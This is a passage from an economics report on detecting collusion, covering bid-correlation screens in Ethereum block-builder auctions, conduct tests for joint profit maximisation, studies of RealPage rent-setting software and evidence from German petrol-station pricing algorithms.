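Like Bajari and Ye, Xu and colleagues correlated the residuals of each pair of bidders. They calculated the residuals by subtracting three things from each bid: the level common to all bids in that auction, the builder's tendency to bid high or low, and the builder's usual response to public facts about the auction. Public information did not explain 44.5% of the variation between bidders.

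A transaction that every builder receives raises all the bids about equally, so subtracting the common level removes its effect. A bundle that only two builders receive raises both of their residuals. Two builders can also look linked because both respond more strongly than the others to the same event. Suppose a price swing makes a block more valuable, and two well-equipped builders raise their bids by 12 while two others raise theirs by 8. Subtracting the average rise of 10 leaves residuals of 2, 2, −2 and −2. Each pair appears to move together, although all four builders reacted separately. The regression avoids this error only if its public facts include the price swing.

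Xu and colleagues used a permutation baseline to estimate how much correlation chance alone would produce. Shuffling a builder's residuals pairs its bid in one auction with a rival's bid in another. This preserves the spread of each builder's bids but removes any link between the two builders' bids, so the correlations that remain are due to sampling chance.

Requiring a longer shared record changes which pairs qualify, so they also followed a fixed set of 55 pairs, each with at least 3,000 auctions in common, and varied how many of those auctions they used:

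| Auctions used per pair | Correlation that 5% of real pairs exceed | Correlation that 5% of shuffled pairs exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.153 |
| 300 | 0.902 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 0.893 | 0.028 |

Thirty times as much data reduced the chance correlations by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30, as statistical theory predicts. The figure for real pairs hardly changed, because some pairs really do move together much more than others, and more data doesn't remove those differences.

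To flag only 5% of honest pairs, a screen needs a threshold that only 5% of them exceed. More data makes the estimate of that threshold more precise but can't lower the threshold itself. With 1,000 shared auctions, Bajari and Ye's independence test would flag any pair with a correlation above about 0.06.

### Three attempts to lower the threshold

Some of the strongest correlations arise because one operator bids under several names. One operator in these data has six. Pairs of names belonging to the same operator had a median correlation of 0.906, and five such pairs, with correlations as high as 0.992, hardly ever displaced each other as the leading bidder. A screen for collusion would flag these pairs first, but an operator can't conspire with itself. Under US law, neither can a parent company conspire with its wholly owned subsidiary.

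Removing the known same-operator pairs left a threshold of 0.81. Elsewhere, Xu and colleagues report that the same kind of cleaning lowered it only from 0.916 to 0.905, and they don't reconcile the two results. The cleaning was far from complete in either case, as their labels identified the operators of only 9 of the 39 bidders over the 24 days. This was partly because one of the two labelling methods can identify a builder only through a block it has won.

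This matters because the threshold depends on very few pairs. Thirty-nine bidders could form 741 pairs, but only 164 had shared at least 1,000 auctions. The top 5% of those 164 is about eight pairs, and the top 5% of the 55 pairs in the table is fewer than three. A few unidentified same-operator pairs could account for much of what remains.

Xu and colleagues next removed pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time, assuming that they shared infrastructure. This lowered the threshold to 0.50. However, Wu and colleagues describe builders who hold back their real bids until the last possible moment, a tactic that was already spreading in 2023. Rivals who wait for the same deadline will also submit at nearly the same time. If the filter removed such honest rivals, 0.50 is too low. It could also be too high, because one operator's identities might submit at different times and stay in the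 sample.

The second repair was to remove common factors, estimated as principal components. These are patterns of movement that many bidders share, calculated from the bids themselves. The five largest accounted for 85.8% of the variation. After Xu and colleagues removed them, 5% of real pairs still had correlations above 0.825, while the chance level rose from 0.114 to 0.233. Removing them probably forces the residuals to offset one another, much as giving each road contract its own constant does. It could also hide a large ring, because the ring's joint movement would be one of the patterns removed.

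The third repair, a longer record, fails for the reason given in the table. Xu and colleagues describe the thresholds of 0.50 and 0.81 as 20 to 32 times what sampling error alone would require to avoid any false alarms across all the pairs. That comparison assumes 20,000 shared auctions, but the 24 days contain only 5,408. The thresholds are about 6 to 9 times the 0.0875 that they obtained by shuffling the actual data. This smaller gap still supports their conclusion.

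A screen with such a threshold would miss the correlation of 0.053 that the same researchers found between deployments of one language model, which is about a tenth of even the lower threshold. It could also miss larger effects. They estimate that five builders whose residuals had correlations of 0.50 would cost proposers 4.6% of their revenue, and that the loss would be 10.6% at 0.905. For two builders, the losses would be 0.5% and 0.9%.

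### Are the correlated builders honest?

Xu and colleagues treat a pair as part of the honest population unless they can trace both identities to one operator. They fairly describe this population as "lawful-or-unattributed", but it may include an unknown number of colluders. If it does, the colluders' correlations help set the threshold meant to catch them, and make it too high. Simulations by Wu, Thiery and colleagues, in *To Compete or To Collude*, suggest that builders in a decentralised market would have an incentive to collude, but aren't evidence that builders have done so.

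Some builders coordinate openly. BuilderNet launched in November 2024 as a network in which three organisations, Flashbots, Beaverbuild and Nethermind, run the same block-building software and share the transactions they receive. In *Questions about BuilderNet Block‑Building, Refund Rule, and TEE Guarantees*, on Flashbots' forum, 82y31 asked whether the operators bid against one another. Those who replied explained that the operators coordinate their bids and try to outbid only outside builders. The stated purpose is to keep more of each block's value and refund it to users.

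Suppose two operators each have a block worth $100 and the best outsider can pay $80. If the operators competed, they would push the payment to the proposer towards $100, but together they can win with about $81. BuilderNet's website still lists bid coordination among its features, and Zhang and colleagues report that the network produced 25.5% of blocks by January 2026.

The operators communicate and act on a joint plan, so this is coordination under the definition used here. They do it openly, but that doesn't settle whether competition law allows it. Including these operators in the honest population will probably raise the threshold, so the 5% false positive rate depends on a legal judgement as well as on the data.

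The contents of losing blocks could help separate shared inputs from linked bidding. Pahari and Canidio obtained these contents from a relay, but only for 28 auctions. With data from more auctions, an analyst could check whether two builders' residuals remain correlated after accounting for the private transactions that both had. If the correlation disappeared, the builders would probably have been reacting to the same bundles. If it remained, the analyst would still have to rule out that the builders were each following the leading bid.

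Other markets may have much lower thresholds. Bids for road contracts are sealed, and few firms would bid on one job under six names. The logic applies wherever honest pairs differ in how closely they move, but each authority would have to measure those differences in its own market, using bidders it has good reason to think honest. Ethereum's auction may also change. *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that developers scheduled a test network upgrade for October 26, 2026, that builds the division between proposers and builders into Ethereum's rules.

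### Counting decision-makers

One operator using several names can leave the same bidding pattern as a group of colluding rivals, so Xu and colleagues propose asking how many independent decision-makers a market contains. They measure this with the Herfindahl index, the sum of participants' squared shares. Four equal participants give an index of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and a single participant gives 1.

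On one day of bids, the concentration index across 40 identities was 0.0655, with each identity's share measured by how often it had the leading bid. Grouping the identities by known operator left 23 bidders and raised the index to 0.2277. That is roughly the concentration of a market with four or five equal bidders, compared with about 15 before the grouping.

Competition authorities usually multiply the index by 10,000, so this is a rise from 655 to 2,277. For comparison, PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far* describes a draft of the 2023 US merger guidelines under which a merger could trigger a challenge if it raised the index by 100 points and left it above 1,800. US agencies have since decided to keep using the 2023 guidelines, according to Global Legal Post. These thresholds apply to market shares, however, and a builder can often lead the bidding without winning the block.

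Shares of completed blocks give a different result. *No Place to Hide* (2026), a study of attacks on traders' private orders, lists the largest builders' shares from November 2025 to April 2026. Titan built 47.7% of blocks, and BuilderNet's three operators built 13.6%, 5.7% and 5.2%. The index for the listed builders is about 0.275 if BuilderNet's operators are counted separately and about 0.310 if they are counted as one. How they are counted matters less here because Titan alone contributes 0.228 in both cases.

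BuilderNet can be treated as one decision-maker or three, depending on the purpose of the count. The operators don't compete on price, so a proposer hoping for rival bids should count them as one. But each operator can refuse to include transactions from certain addresses, so a user worried about censorship has reason to count three.

Operator labels will usually miss some links. The two sets used for the one-day analysis covered only 24 of 48 builders. Xu and colleagues therefore tested whether correlated residuals could reveal which builders share an operator, and found that a known same-operator pair had a higher correlation than another pair about 95% of the time. Because the known pairs came from only six operators, the plausible range for this estimate is wide, from 75% to 99%. Adding groups based on bidding behaviour to the labels reduced the count to 20 and raised the index to 0.2782.

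Grouping identities by behaviour alone was less reliable. At one setting, the method split five identities that belonged to a single operator and merged two separately labelled operators that together accounted for 17.5% of leading bids. It could also merge two independent builders who receive the same searchers' bundles, so a count based on correlations can mistake a common reaction for common control. Ownership records or operators' disclosures avoid that error, but they must come from outside the bidding data.

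## Price and occupancy data: testing whether rivals maximise profit jointly

Rivals may charge high prices because they coordinate or because their costs are high, and investigators rarely see those costs. But with data on each firm's prices and sales, an analyst can estimate how customers respond to prices, then infer the costs at which those prices would maximise profit. In a conduct test, the analyst infers costs twice, first assuming that each firm maximises its own profit and then assuming that the firms maximise their joint profit, and judges which set of costs is more believable.

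### Working backwards from price to cost

In the invented market, each of two petrol stations sells 10 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r its rival's. Suppose an investigator has estimated this demand and finds each station charging 5.50 and selling 4.5 units. When one station raises its price by 1, it loses 2 units, and its rival gains one of them.

Each station's price should satisfy this condition, where q is its sales, c its cost per unit and c′ its rival's:

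q − 2(p − c) + τ(r − c′) = 0

The first term is the extra revenue from charging existing customers slightly more, and the second is the margin lost on those who leave. The third is the margin the rival earns on the customers it picks up, weighted by τ, which is 0 if each station cares only about its own profit and 1 if the stations maximise joint profit. With τ at 0, each station's margin is half its sales, or 2.25, which implies a cost of 3.25. With τ at 1, the margin is 4.50 and the implied cost is 1.

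Both answers fit the data. To choose between them, the investigator needs a factor that affects demand but should not affect cost. Suppose a new housing estate brings in more drivers, so that each station's demand rises to 13 − 2p + r. Both stations now charge 7 and sell 6 units. Separate profit maximisation implies that the cost has risen from 3.25 to 4, while joint maximisation implies that it is still 1. New houses shouldn't make petrol more expensive to supply, so the investigator favours joint maximisation.

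### Bresnahan's argument and Corts's objection

That conclusion may be premature, because costs can rise with output. Suppose that when a station sells q units, supplying one more costs 1 + 0.5q. That cost is 3.25 when the station sells 4.5 units and 4 when it sells 6. Two competing stations with this cost would charge 5.50 before the estate opened and 7 afterwards. They would match the colluding stations however many drivers arrived, so observing more new estates could not separate the two explanations.

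The economist Timothy Bresnahan showed in 1982 how to separate the two explanations. The analyst needs a change in how sensitive customers are to price, not only in how many customers there are. Suppose the estate is never built, but a price-comparison app appears. A station now loses 3 units instead of 2 when it raises its price by 1, although each station would still sell 4.5 units if both charged 5.50. Colluding stations with a constant cost of 1 would cut their price to about 4.38, while competing stations with the rising cost would cut theirs to about 5.22. Steven Berry and Philip Haile extended the argument in 2014 to markets where products differ, such as apartments. In those markets, the entry of a similar rival product can serve the same purpose as the app.

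In 1999, Kenneth Corts objected that the method infers the markup from how prices respond to changes in demand. This inference can fail when a threat of retaliation sustains collusion, because the temptation to cheat also changes with demand. In the invented market, a station could gain 2.53 for one day by undercutting a price of 5.50. Suppose the threat is just strong enough to deter that gain. On a busy day, when demand is 13 − 2p + r, undercutting a price of 7 would gain 4.50, so the stations can't hold that price. The highest price they can hold is 6.50, where undercutting again gains 2.53.

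The two colluding stations therefore raise their price by 1 between a quiet day and a busy one, as they would if they were competing. The implied cost is 3.25 on both days if we assume they maximise profit separately, but 1 on the quiet day and 0 on the busy one if we assume they maximise it jointly. The test would wrongly indicate that they are not colluding.

Even so, the method has worked fairly well in at least one industry. In 1998, David Genesove and Wallace Mullin tested it on American sugar refining a century earlier, where they could calculate costs directly. The method's estimate came close to the true markup, though it somewhat understated market power. In 2009, Steven Puller partly answered Corts by showing that if all the colluding firms face the same temptation to cheat in a given period, the analyst can account for it by giving each period its own constant. The remaining evidence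 comes from differences between firms within a period, so Puller's approach doesn't help with two identical stations.

Many economists now compare two complete models instead of estimating τ. Hong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *An Instrumental Variables Approach to Testing Firm Conduct under a Bertrand-Nash Framework*, explain that such comparisons remain informative even if the analyst's model of demand or costs is partly wrong. But the comparison identifies only the better of the two models. In Corts's case, neither model is right, and the comparison still favours competition.

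Hong and colleagues also propose a shortcut that doesn't require a full model of demand. A firm that colludes with a rival should set its prices as if it owned the rival's products. So the analyst predicts the firm's prices twice, once as if rivals owned the suspected partners' products and once as if the firm did, and sees which prediction fits better. Applied to South Korean instant noodles, the method showed no sign of the collusion that the country's competition authority had suspected, which agrees with court rulings in the case.

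### Two things rent-setting software might do

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) applies a conduct test to US landlords who use software to set rents. Until the end of 2017, two programs dominated this market, RealPage's YieldStar and another company's Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage then bought. Managers reportedly accept 80–90% of recommended rents.

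RealPage says that its software uses anonymised rent data from many sources to estimate how sensitive demand is to price. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that this leaves open whose demand the software uses. It might use the demand that one landlord faces, which would lead to competitive rents, or the demand that all its clients face together, which is less sensitive to price and would lead to higher rents.

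Such software could also help landlords who are only competing. A landlord without it may be slow to notice that demand has fallen, and keep asking last year's rent while apartments stand empty. When demand rises, the same landlord fills the building too cheaply. Calder-Wang and Kim call the correction of these mistakes responsive pricing. It leads to different predictions from coordinated pricing, by which they mean rents that maximise the clients' joint profit:

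| | Responsive pricing in a slump | Responsive pricing in a boom | Coordinated pricing at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters' rents compared with non-adopters' | lower | higher | the same or higher |
| Adopters' occupancy compared with non-adopters' | higher | lower | lower |
| Adopters' rents as adoption spreads | fall | rise | rise |
| Adopters' occupancy as adoption spreads | falls | rises | falls |

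Lower rents among adopters in a slump would be evidence of responsive pricing. Higher rents in a boom would show little, because responsive pricing and coordination both predict them. A researcher with data only from boom years could easily mistake responsive pricing for coordination.

### Rents and vacancies from 2005 to 2019

Calder-Wang and Kim used annual records of asking rents and occupancy from Moody's, covering 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. The 2019 data included 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. They searched conference surveys, press releases and social media to find out who used which pricing software. By 2019, about 25% of the buildings and 34% of the apartments used such software, and all of the 20 largest management companies had adopted it.

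The study compared adopters with non-adopters in the same metropolitan area and the same quarter of the rent range. In its preferred estimate, adoption lowered rents by about 3.8% in 2009, during the Great Recession. From 2015 to 2018 it raised rents by 2–3% and lowered occupancy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The fall in rents in 2009 is good evidence of responsive pricing, since coordination alone would not produce it. The occupancy evidence is weaker, because the rise of about 0.4 percentage points in adopters' occupancy in 2009 was not statistically significant.

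Buildings using a pricing program had higher rents and lower occupancy where more of their neighbours used the same program. When YieldStar's share of the apartments in a census tract was 10 percentage points higher, rents in YieldStar buildings were about 0.4% higher and occupancy was 0.4 points lower. For LRO, the figures were 0.7% and 0.6 points. The share of apartments using the other program made no significant difference.

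Higher rents combined with lower occupancy suggest coordination. If a landlord raises the rent, some tenants will move to a nearby building. A group of landlords that sets rents jointly loses less from these moves when it includes more of the nearby buildings. Responsive pricing would move rents and occupancy in the same direction. So would stronger demand, since a neighbourhood that is becoming fashionable should have both higher rents and fewer empty apartments.

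But rising costs would also push rents up and occupancy down, without any coordination. If insurance and repairs become more expensive in the neighbourhoods where the software spreads fastest, each landlord there separately raises the rent and loses some tenants. Calder-Wang and Kim think it unlikely that one building's costs depend on its neighbours' choice of software, but they can't rule out that both have a common cause. The result also depends on how they define neighbourhoods. When they used the larger zip code areas, the effects for YieldStar were no longer significant.

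RealPage's purchase of LRO could have provided a cleaner test. If YieldStar and LRO had each coordinated their own clients' rents, and the purchase combined the two groups, rents should have risen most where the programs had split the market. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant change over the following year. Neither program may have been coordinating rents, or the groups may have stayed separate. RealPage says that LRO still had no access to YieldStar's data in 2024.

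### The conduct test for apartments

To separate conduct from cost, Calder-Wang and Kim modelled how renters in ten cities chose apartments from 2009 to 2019. In the model, each renter compares rents, bedrooms, building age and quality, and richer renters mind high rents less. Calder-Wang and Kim fitted the model to the occupancy records and to census data on which kinds of household live in which kinds of apartment.

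They estimate that a typical building loses about 3.3% of its tenants if it alone raises its rent by 1%. If all the buildings in the data do so, they lose only about 1.3%. Coordination would therefore raise profits, but the gain is limited because about 79% of tenants who leave one of these buildings move to rental housing outside the data, such as smaller buildings, which a joint rent rise would not cover.

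The pricing condition is a larger version of the one for the petrol stations. For each type of apartment j, such as the two-bedroom apartments in one building:

Dⱼ + Σₒ (pₖ − cₖ) ∂Dₖ/∂pⱼ + τ Σₛ (pₖ − cₖ) ∂Dₖ/∂pⱼ = 0

D is the number of apartments rented, p the rent and c the marginal cost. The sum marked o runs over the apartment types that the landlord owns, including j, and the sum marked s runs over those of other landlords who use the same software. The derivative ∂Dₖ/∂pⱼ is the change in the number of type k apartments rented as the rent of type j rises. When τ is 0, each landlord maximises its own profit, and when τ is 1, the landlords who use the software maximise their joint profit.

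Solving the condition gives two costs for each apartment type, one for each value of τ. Calder-Wang and Kim then remove the part of each cost that comes from the apartment type itself or from a building being nearly full. The remaining cost should be unrelated to how closely the apartment resembles its rivals. If a tower of similar two-bedroom apartments opens across the road, a landlord has to accept a lower margin, but the cost of repairs shouldn't change. The better model is the one whose remaining costs are less related to such changes.

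The test statistic measures the difference between the two models relative to its standard error. A value above 1.96 favours joint maximisation, and one below −1.96 favours separate maximisation.

| Landlords who might be maximising profit jointly | Years | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YieldStar users | 2009–2017 | 2.82 | favours joint maximisation |
| LRO users | 2009–2017 | 2.21 | favours joint maximisation |
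| All users of either program, after the purchase | 2018–2019 | 1.48 | cannot tell |
| YieldStar users together with LRO users | 2009–2017 | 0.46 | cannot tell |

When Calder-Wang and Kim treated all buildings under one management company as a single firm, the statistics for YieldStar and LRO stayed above 1.96, at 2.21 and 2.14. These margins are not large, particularly as the standard errors come from only 50 random resamples of the data. In the last row, the test could not distinguish competition from coordination between users of different programs, so it doesn't show that they competed.

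Corts's objection applies here too. Both models assume that landlords choose rents one period at a time, without threats or rewards. The cost equation has a constant for each apartment type but not for each year, so it doesn't include Puller's correction. Calder-Wang and Kim defend the one-period model by arguing that leases usually last at least a year and that rents don't change as a deadline approaches the way air fares do. This is a fair answer for seasonal pricing, but it doesn't address the possibility that landlords refrain from undercutting rivals because they fear retaliation.

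### The same prices from a shared mistake

A finding of joint profit maximisation describes the markups but does not explain how they came about. Calder-Wang and Kim say they do not detect an "act" of coordination. They use "coordination" to mean only that markups fit joint maximisation, which is broader than the definition used here.

One innocent cause they suggest is bad statistics. Suppose the two petrol stations use the same program, which raises and lowers both prices together to measure how customers respond. When both prices rise by 1, each station loses only 1 unit, because it loses 2 from its own price rise and gains 1 from its rival's. The program therefore estimates that customers are half as sensitive to price as they really are. It then recommends 5.50, the price that would maximise each station's own profit if that estimate were right. This is also the price that maximises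 their joint profit.

Neither station has agreed to anything, and the program isn't designed to protect one from the other. Both are reacting to the same mistaken estimate, so this is a common reaction. A conduct test would still correctly favour joint maximisation, because the markups are at the joint level. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies how software with a mistaken model of demand can push prices above the competitive level, and uses Calder-Wang and Kim's rental demand model as a more realistic check on its results.

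An investigator would have to see how the software calculates its recommendations to tell whether rents are high because its clients share a faulty estimate or because the program was designed to maximise their joint profit. Calder-Wang and Kim, who had no access to the code, suggest that authorities treat a positive test as a reason to investigate further. The remedy would depend on what the authorities found, since correcting the estimate would lower rents only in the first case.

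### Why the estimate is $25 in one place and $53 in another

In their paper of February 18, 2026, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint profit maximisation added an average of $24.90 to the monthly rent of apartments using the software in 2019, about 1.4% of the average rent of $1,798. In slides presented at an FTC conference six days later, they put the figure at $53.

The two figures rest on different assumptions about RealPage's purchase of LRO. The $24.90 figure is for the case where YieldStar users maximised profit jointly with one another, and LRO users did the same, but the two groups stayed separate. The paper also calculates a figure of $53.10 for the case where the merged company maximised profit across all its customers. The slides present the higher figure without stating that assumption.

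The lower figure has better support because the test didn't find that all users fully maximised profit jointly after the purchase, and the paper argues that the two programs had not been integrated. The $53 is better read as an estimate of how much rents might have risen if RealPage had combined them.

With 4.2 million apartments using the software, $24.90 a month comes to about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. The paper gives an annual total of $1.5 billion, which does not match its monthly total. Both totals apply a ten-city average to the whole country. Calder-Wang and Kim think their estimate is probably too low, because landlords without the software would raise their own rents when competing buildings became more expensive. But the $24.90 is the difference between two models' predictions, not a measured rise in rents, and it could be too high or too low if neither model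 describes landlords well.

It also does not measure the software's full effect. In Seattle in 2009, few landlords had adopted the software, and responsive pricing lowered adopters' rents by more than coordination raised them. By 2019, both effects raised adopters' rents.

### Could better information explain the rents?

Software that pools data could also change rents by telling landlords more about demand, even if the landlords still compete. In the invented market, suppose demand is equally likely to be 7 − 2p + r or 13 − 2p + r, and the cost is 1. If neither station knows which it is, both charge 4. If a vendor tells them both, they charge 3 when demand is weak and 5 when it is strong. An investigator who looked only at busy days would see the price rise from 4 to 5 after the stations hired the vendor, even though they were still competing.

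Investigators seldom know what each firm knew, but they can test all the possible patterns of private information at once. Bergemann and Morris show that the outcomes that could arise under at least one such pattern are exactly the Bayes correlated equilibria, which extend Aumann's correlated equilibrium. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) applies the same result to competing sellers whose private information may be correlated.

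*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study RealPage's effect on rents. It looks for every level of marginal cost that could explain the observed rents under some pattern of information if each landlord maximised its own profit, without assuming what landlords knew. Their forecasts of demand may be imprecise but must match actual demand on average, so landlords can't all be too optimistic year after year. The aim is to separate rents that better information could explain from rents so high that only a threat of punishment could sustain them. The abstract describes this design but gives no estimates.

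The petrol market shows how such a test could work. Whatever the vendor tells the stations, publicly or privately, competing stations with a cost of 1 will always charge between 3 and 5, and their average price will be 4. If their average price is 5.50, information alone can't explain it unless the cost is 3.25. In a realistic model of demand, a range of costs may fit the observed prices. The analyst then needs independent evidence of what it costs to supply an apartment, much as Bajari and Ye needed experts to say what margins were normal in road repairs.

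Landlords who pass the test may still have coordinated, because this report counts pooling private figures through a vendor as coordination even if no landlord fears retaliation. The test could show that their rents can be sustained without the threat of punishment, which would matter to economists who define collusion as Harrington does.

### When buildings are nearly full

Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue that landlords have little to gain from coordinating rents. Their paper, *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, models apartments that tenants rent for uncertain periods. A landlord who fills an apartment today gives up the chance to rent it for more next month, so leaving it empty for a while can be worthwhile. The model compares landlords who know only their own occupancy, those who know everyone's, and those who maximise joint profit.

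Landlords gain less from coordinating when their buildings are nearly full, because each can take fewer of the tenants the other loses by raising rent. Suppose two landlords, each with 100 apartments, agree to raise rents. The first loses 10 tenants, 4 of whom want to move to the second's building. If that building has 6 empty apartments, all 4 can move in, and the landlords still collect rent from them. If it has only 1, the landlords lose the rent from the other 3. The fuller the buildings, the closer the rent that maximises joint profit is to the competitive rent. According to an article in PYMNTS, fixed capacity could explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is so small.

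In the same model, sharing occupancy data makes competition stronger, because each landlord responds to its rivals' actual occupancy instead of an average. Pooling data therefore need not raise rents. But this result assumes that landlords keep competing after they share data, and it can't show whether RealPage's clients did.

It is also unclear how often full buildings matter. The average building in Calder-Wang and Kim's data had 194 apartments and was about 93% full, which leaves about 13 empty. Two landlords with such buildings could usually take in each other's departing tenants, though perhaps not in the most popular apartment types. The argument is stronger for small buildings and markets with few vacancies. Calder-Wang and Kim's model accounts for capacity only by letting the cost of renting out another apartment rise as a building fills up, and renters in the model can still choose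 a full building. If renters cannot actually choose full buildings, the model could misjudge how many tenants move between users of the same software, which would affect both the test and the $25 estimate.

Froeb and his co-authors mainly dispute the size of the harm. A test can favour joint maximisation even when the gain from coordination is small, and even 1.4% of the rent is a large sum across 4.2 million apartments.

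### An intermediary that hides what it knows

*Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) addresses both Corts's objection and the debate over information. In its model, an intermediary knows the state of demand but its clients do not. The intermediary chooses what to tell them to maximise the profit they can make from collusion. Clients can still undercut one another, so the intermediary has to keep the temptation to do so low.

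Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the cheaper one serves the whole market. At price p, customers buy s − p units, where s is equally likely to be 6, 10 or 14. A monopolist would charge 3, 5 or 7. Suppose also that the firms value profit in the next period 4/7 as much as profit now. If both know s, they can charge 3 when it is 6 and 5 when it is 10. But when s is 14, undercutting is so profitable that they have to lower the price to about 2.33 to deter it. In 1986, Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner described such price wars during booms.

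An intermediary can raise the firms' average profit from 20.40 to 27 by withholding some information about demand. When s is 6, it tells the firms, and they charge 3. In both higher states, it says only that s is above 6 and recommends a price of 6. The firms then expect s to be 12 on average. Undercutting would gain a firm 18 at once and cost it future profits also worth 18, so it has no reason to undercut. If it knew that s was 14, it would expect to gain 24 and would undercut.

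Under this policy, prices move freely when demand is weak and stay fixed at a high level when it is strong. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest that this pattern may be a sign of collusion and think it resembles Calder-Wang and Kim's results, in which adopters' rents fell sharply in the financial crisis and were modestly higher in other years. RealPage also holds detailed data that it doesn't share with clients, and it makes its recommendations easier to accept than to reject.

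Calder-Wang and Kim take lower rents in 2009 as evidence that pricing software helped landlords respond to falling demand. But in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, an intermediary that serves a cartel also gives its clients accurate bad news, and they cut their prices. So the lower rents show that the software made rents more responsive, but not that the landlords were competing.

However, the model matches RealPage only loosely. Sugaya and Wolitzky have no direct evidence that the company withholds data to stop clients from undercutting, and the company said it did so to reduce the risk of collusion. Their main model leaves out the majority of landlords, who don't use the software. It also assumes identical products, whereas apartments differ in location, size and quality. When they allow products to differ and assume that demand is linear, the cartel's best policy is to disclose everything,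 and the price in booms is no longer fixed.

Fixed prices also have ordinary causes, such as landlords being slow to notice that demand has risen. Annual data make these causes harder to distinguish from coordination, because a rent that changed several times during the year appears only once. An authority could learn more by comparing the vendor's demand forecasts with its recommendations to clients. If the forecasts distinguished strong demand from very strong demand but the recommendations did not, the vendor was probably withholding information, though the reason would still need explaining.

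## Software adoption: before-and-after comparisons

A researcher who knows when each seller adopted pricing software can avoid much of the modelling that a conduct test needs by comparing the seller's prices before and after adoption and checking whether the change depended on its rivals. If the software only helps a seller understand market conditions, it should be as useful to the only petrol station in a village as to one with a competitor across the road, whether or not that competitor uses it too. If the software works by helping sellers coordinate, the lone station should gain nothing, and the other should gain only once its competitor also adopts it.

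In the earlier example, demand is equally likely to be 7 − 2p + r or 13 − 2p + r. If both stations have software that identifies the day's demand, they charge 3 on weak days and 5 on strong ones. If only one station has the software, it charges 3.25 on weak days and 4.75 on strong ones, while its rival charges 4 every day. Prices vary more when both stations have the software, but the average price is 4 in both cases.

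*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows an exception to this reasoning, in which software that reacts to rivals' prices can raise prices even when every firm is competing. Suppose demand is again 10 − 2p + r, and one station's program instantly sets its best reply to whatever the other charges. The slower station knows that the program will partly follow its price increase, so it charges 4.21, and the program charges 4.05. If the program instead copied the slower station's price, that station would do best to charge 5.50, which maximises joint profit. Prices rise in both cases even though only one station has adopted the software.

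### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes almost immediately, and pricing software that learns from data became widely available there in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses the reports of about 16,000 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. It calculates each station's margin by subtracting tax and the nearest regional wholesale price from the retail price.

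The researchers had no list of adopters, because software vendors don't disclose their customers, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They measured how often a petrol station changed its price each day, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival's change. For each measure, they found the week when the station's behaviour changed most clearly. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test.

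Coincidence could produce many such matches. If the three shifts came in random weeks over a 100-week period, two of them would fall within four weeks of each other at about a quarter of stations. But random shifts would be spread across the period, and most of the observed shifts came in mid-2017, just as the software reached the market.

Adopters may also differ from other stations in ways that affect margins. A capable manager, for example, might buy the software but earn more for other reasons. To deal with this, Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as an instrument. Brands often subsidise new technology and train their stations to use it, so a station is more likely to adopt the software if its brand favours it, whatever the station's own manager is like.

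| Market | Who adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One station in the postcode | that station | no significant change |
| Several stations in the postcode | the station in question | up 0.9 cents per litre |
| Two stations | one of them | no change |
| Two stations | both | up 3.2 cents per litre, about 38% |

Where both stations adopted the software, drivers paid about 4 cents more per litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. Stations with no competitor charged about the same on average after adopting it, and their highest prices fell.

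These figures come from the 2021 working paper. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of its authors, summarise a later version that also looks at how strongly prices respond to crude oil shocks and local weather. That version classifies only about 20% of stations as adopters and puts the average rise in margins at roughly 15%, compared with 9% in the working paper. In markets of two or three stations, the rise was still almost 40% where all had adopted. The final article, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), reports that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted.

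This pattern can't easily be explained by software reading the market better, because lone stations and single adopters had the same kind of software and showed no measurable gain. The pattern is also evidence against the simplest form of Brown and MacKay's explanation, though the effect of one fast-reacting station might be too small to detect.

### Why margins took a year to rise

Margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other, since learning algorithms in simulations also take a long time to reach high prices. In two-station markets where both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to match its rival's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely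 to undercut the cheaper one.

A program that only estimates demand would also improve with more data, but then the lone stations' margins should have risen too. Alternatively, the German station owners may have needed months to learn to trust their software. In the laboratory experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), people could choose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. Some repeatedly overrode it and others undercut it, which discouraged adoption. The experiment produced only limited evidence that the algorithm promoted collusion. However, one vendor says that 80–90% of station owners don't interfere with the software.

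Most adopters changed their behaviour in mid-2017 and the records stop in December 2018, so a rise in margins that begins after a year is visible for only about six months. Longer records would show whether the higher margins lasted.

### What the German data leave open

Part of Assad and colleagues' evidence is circular because they inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. They used quick reactions to rivals as one sign of adoption, so it isn't surprising that adopters react quickly to price cuts. The difference between adopters' reactions to cuts and to rises is more informative because it doesn't follow from how they were identified.

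There is some doubt about which software the stations used. A German trade magazine reported in December 2017 that a program from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available to stations since that summer, but the company told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany.

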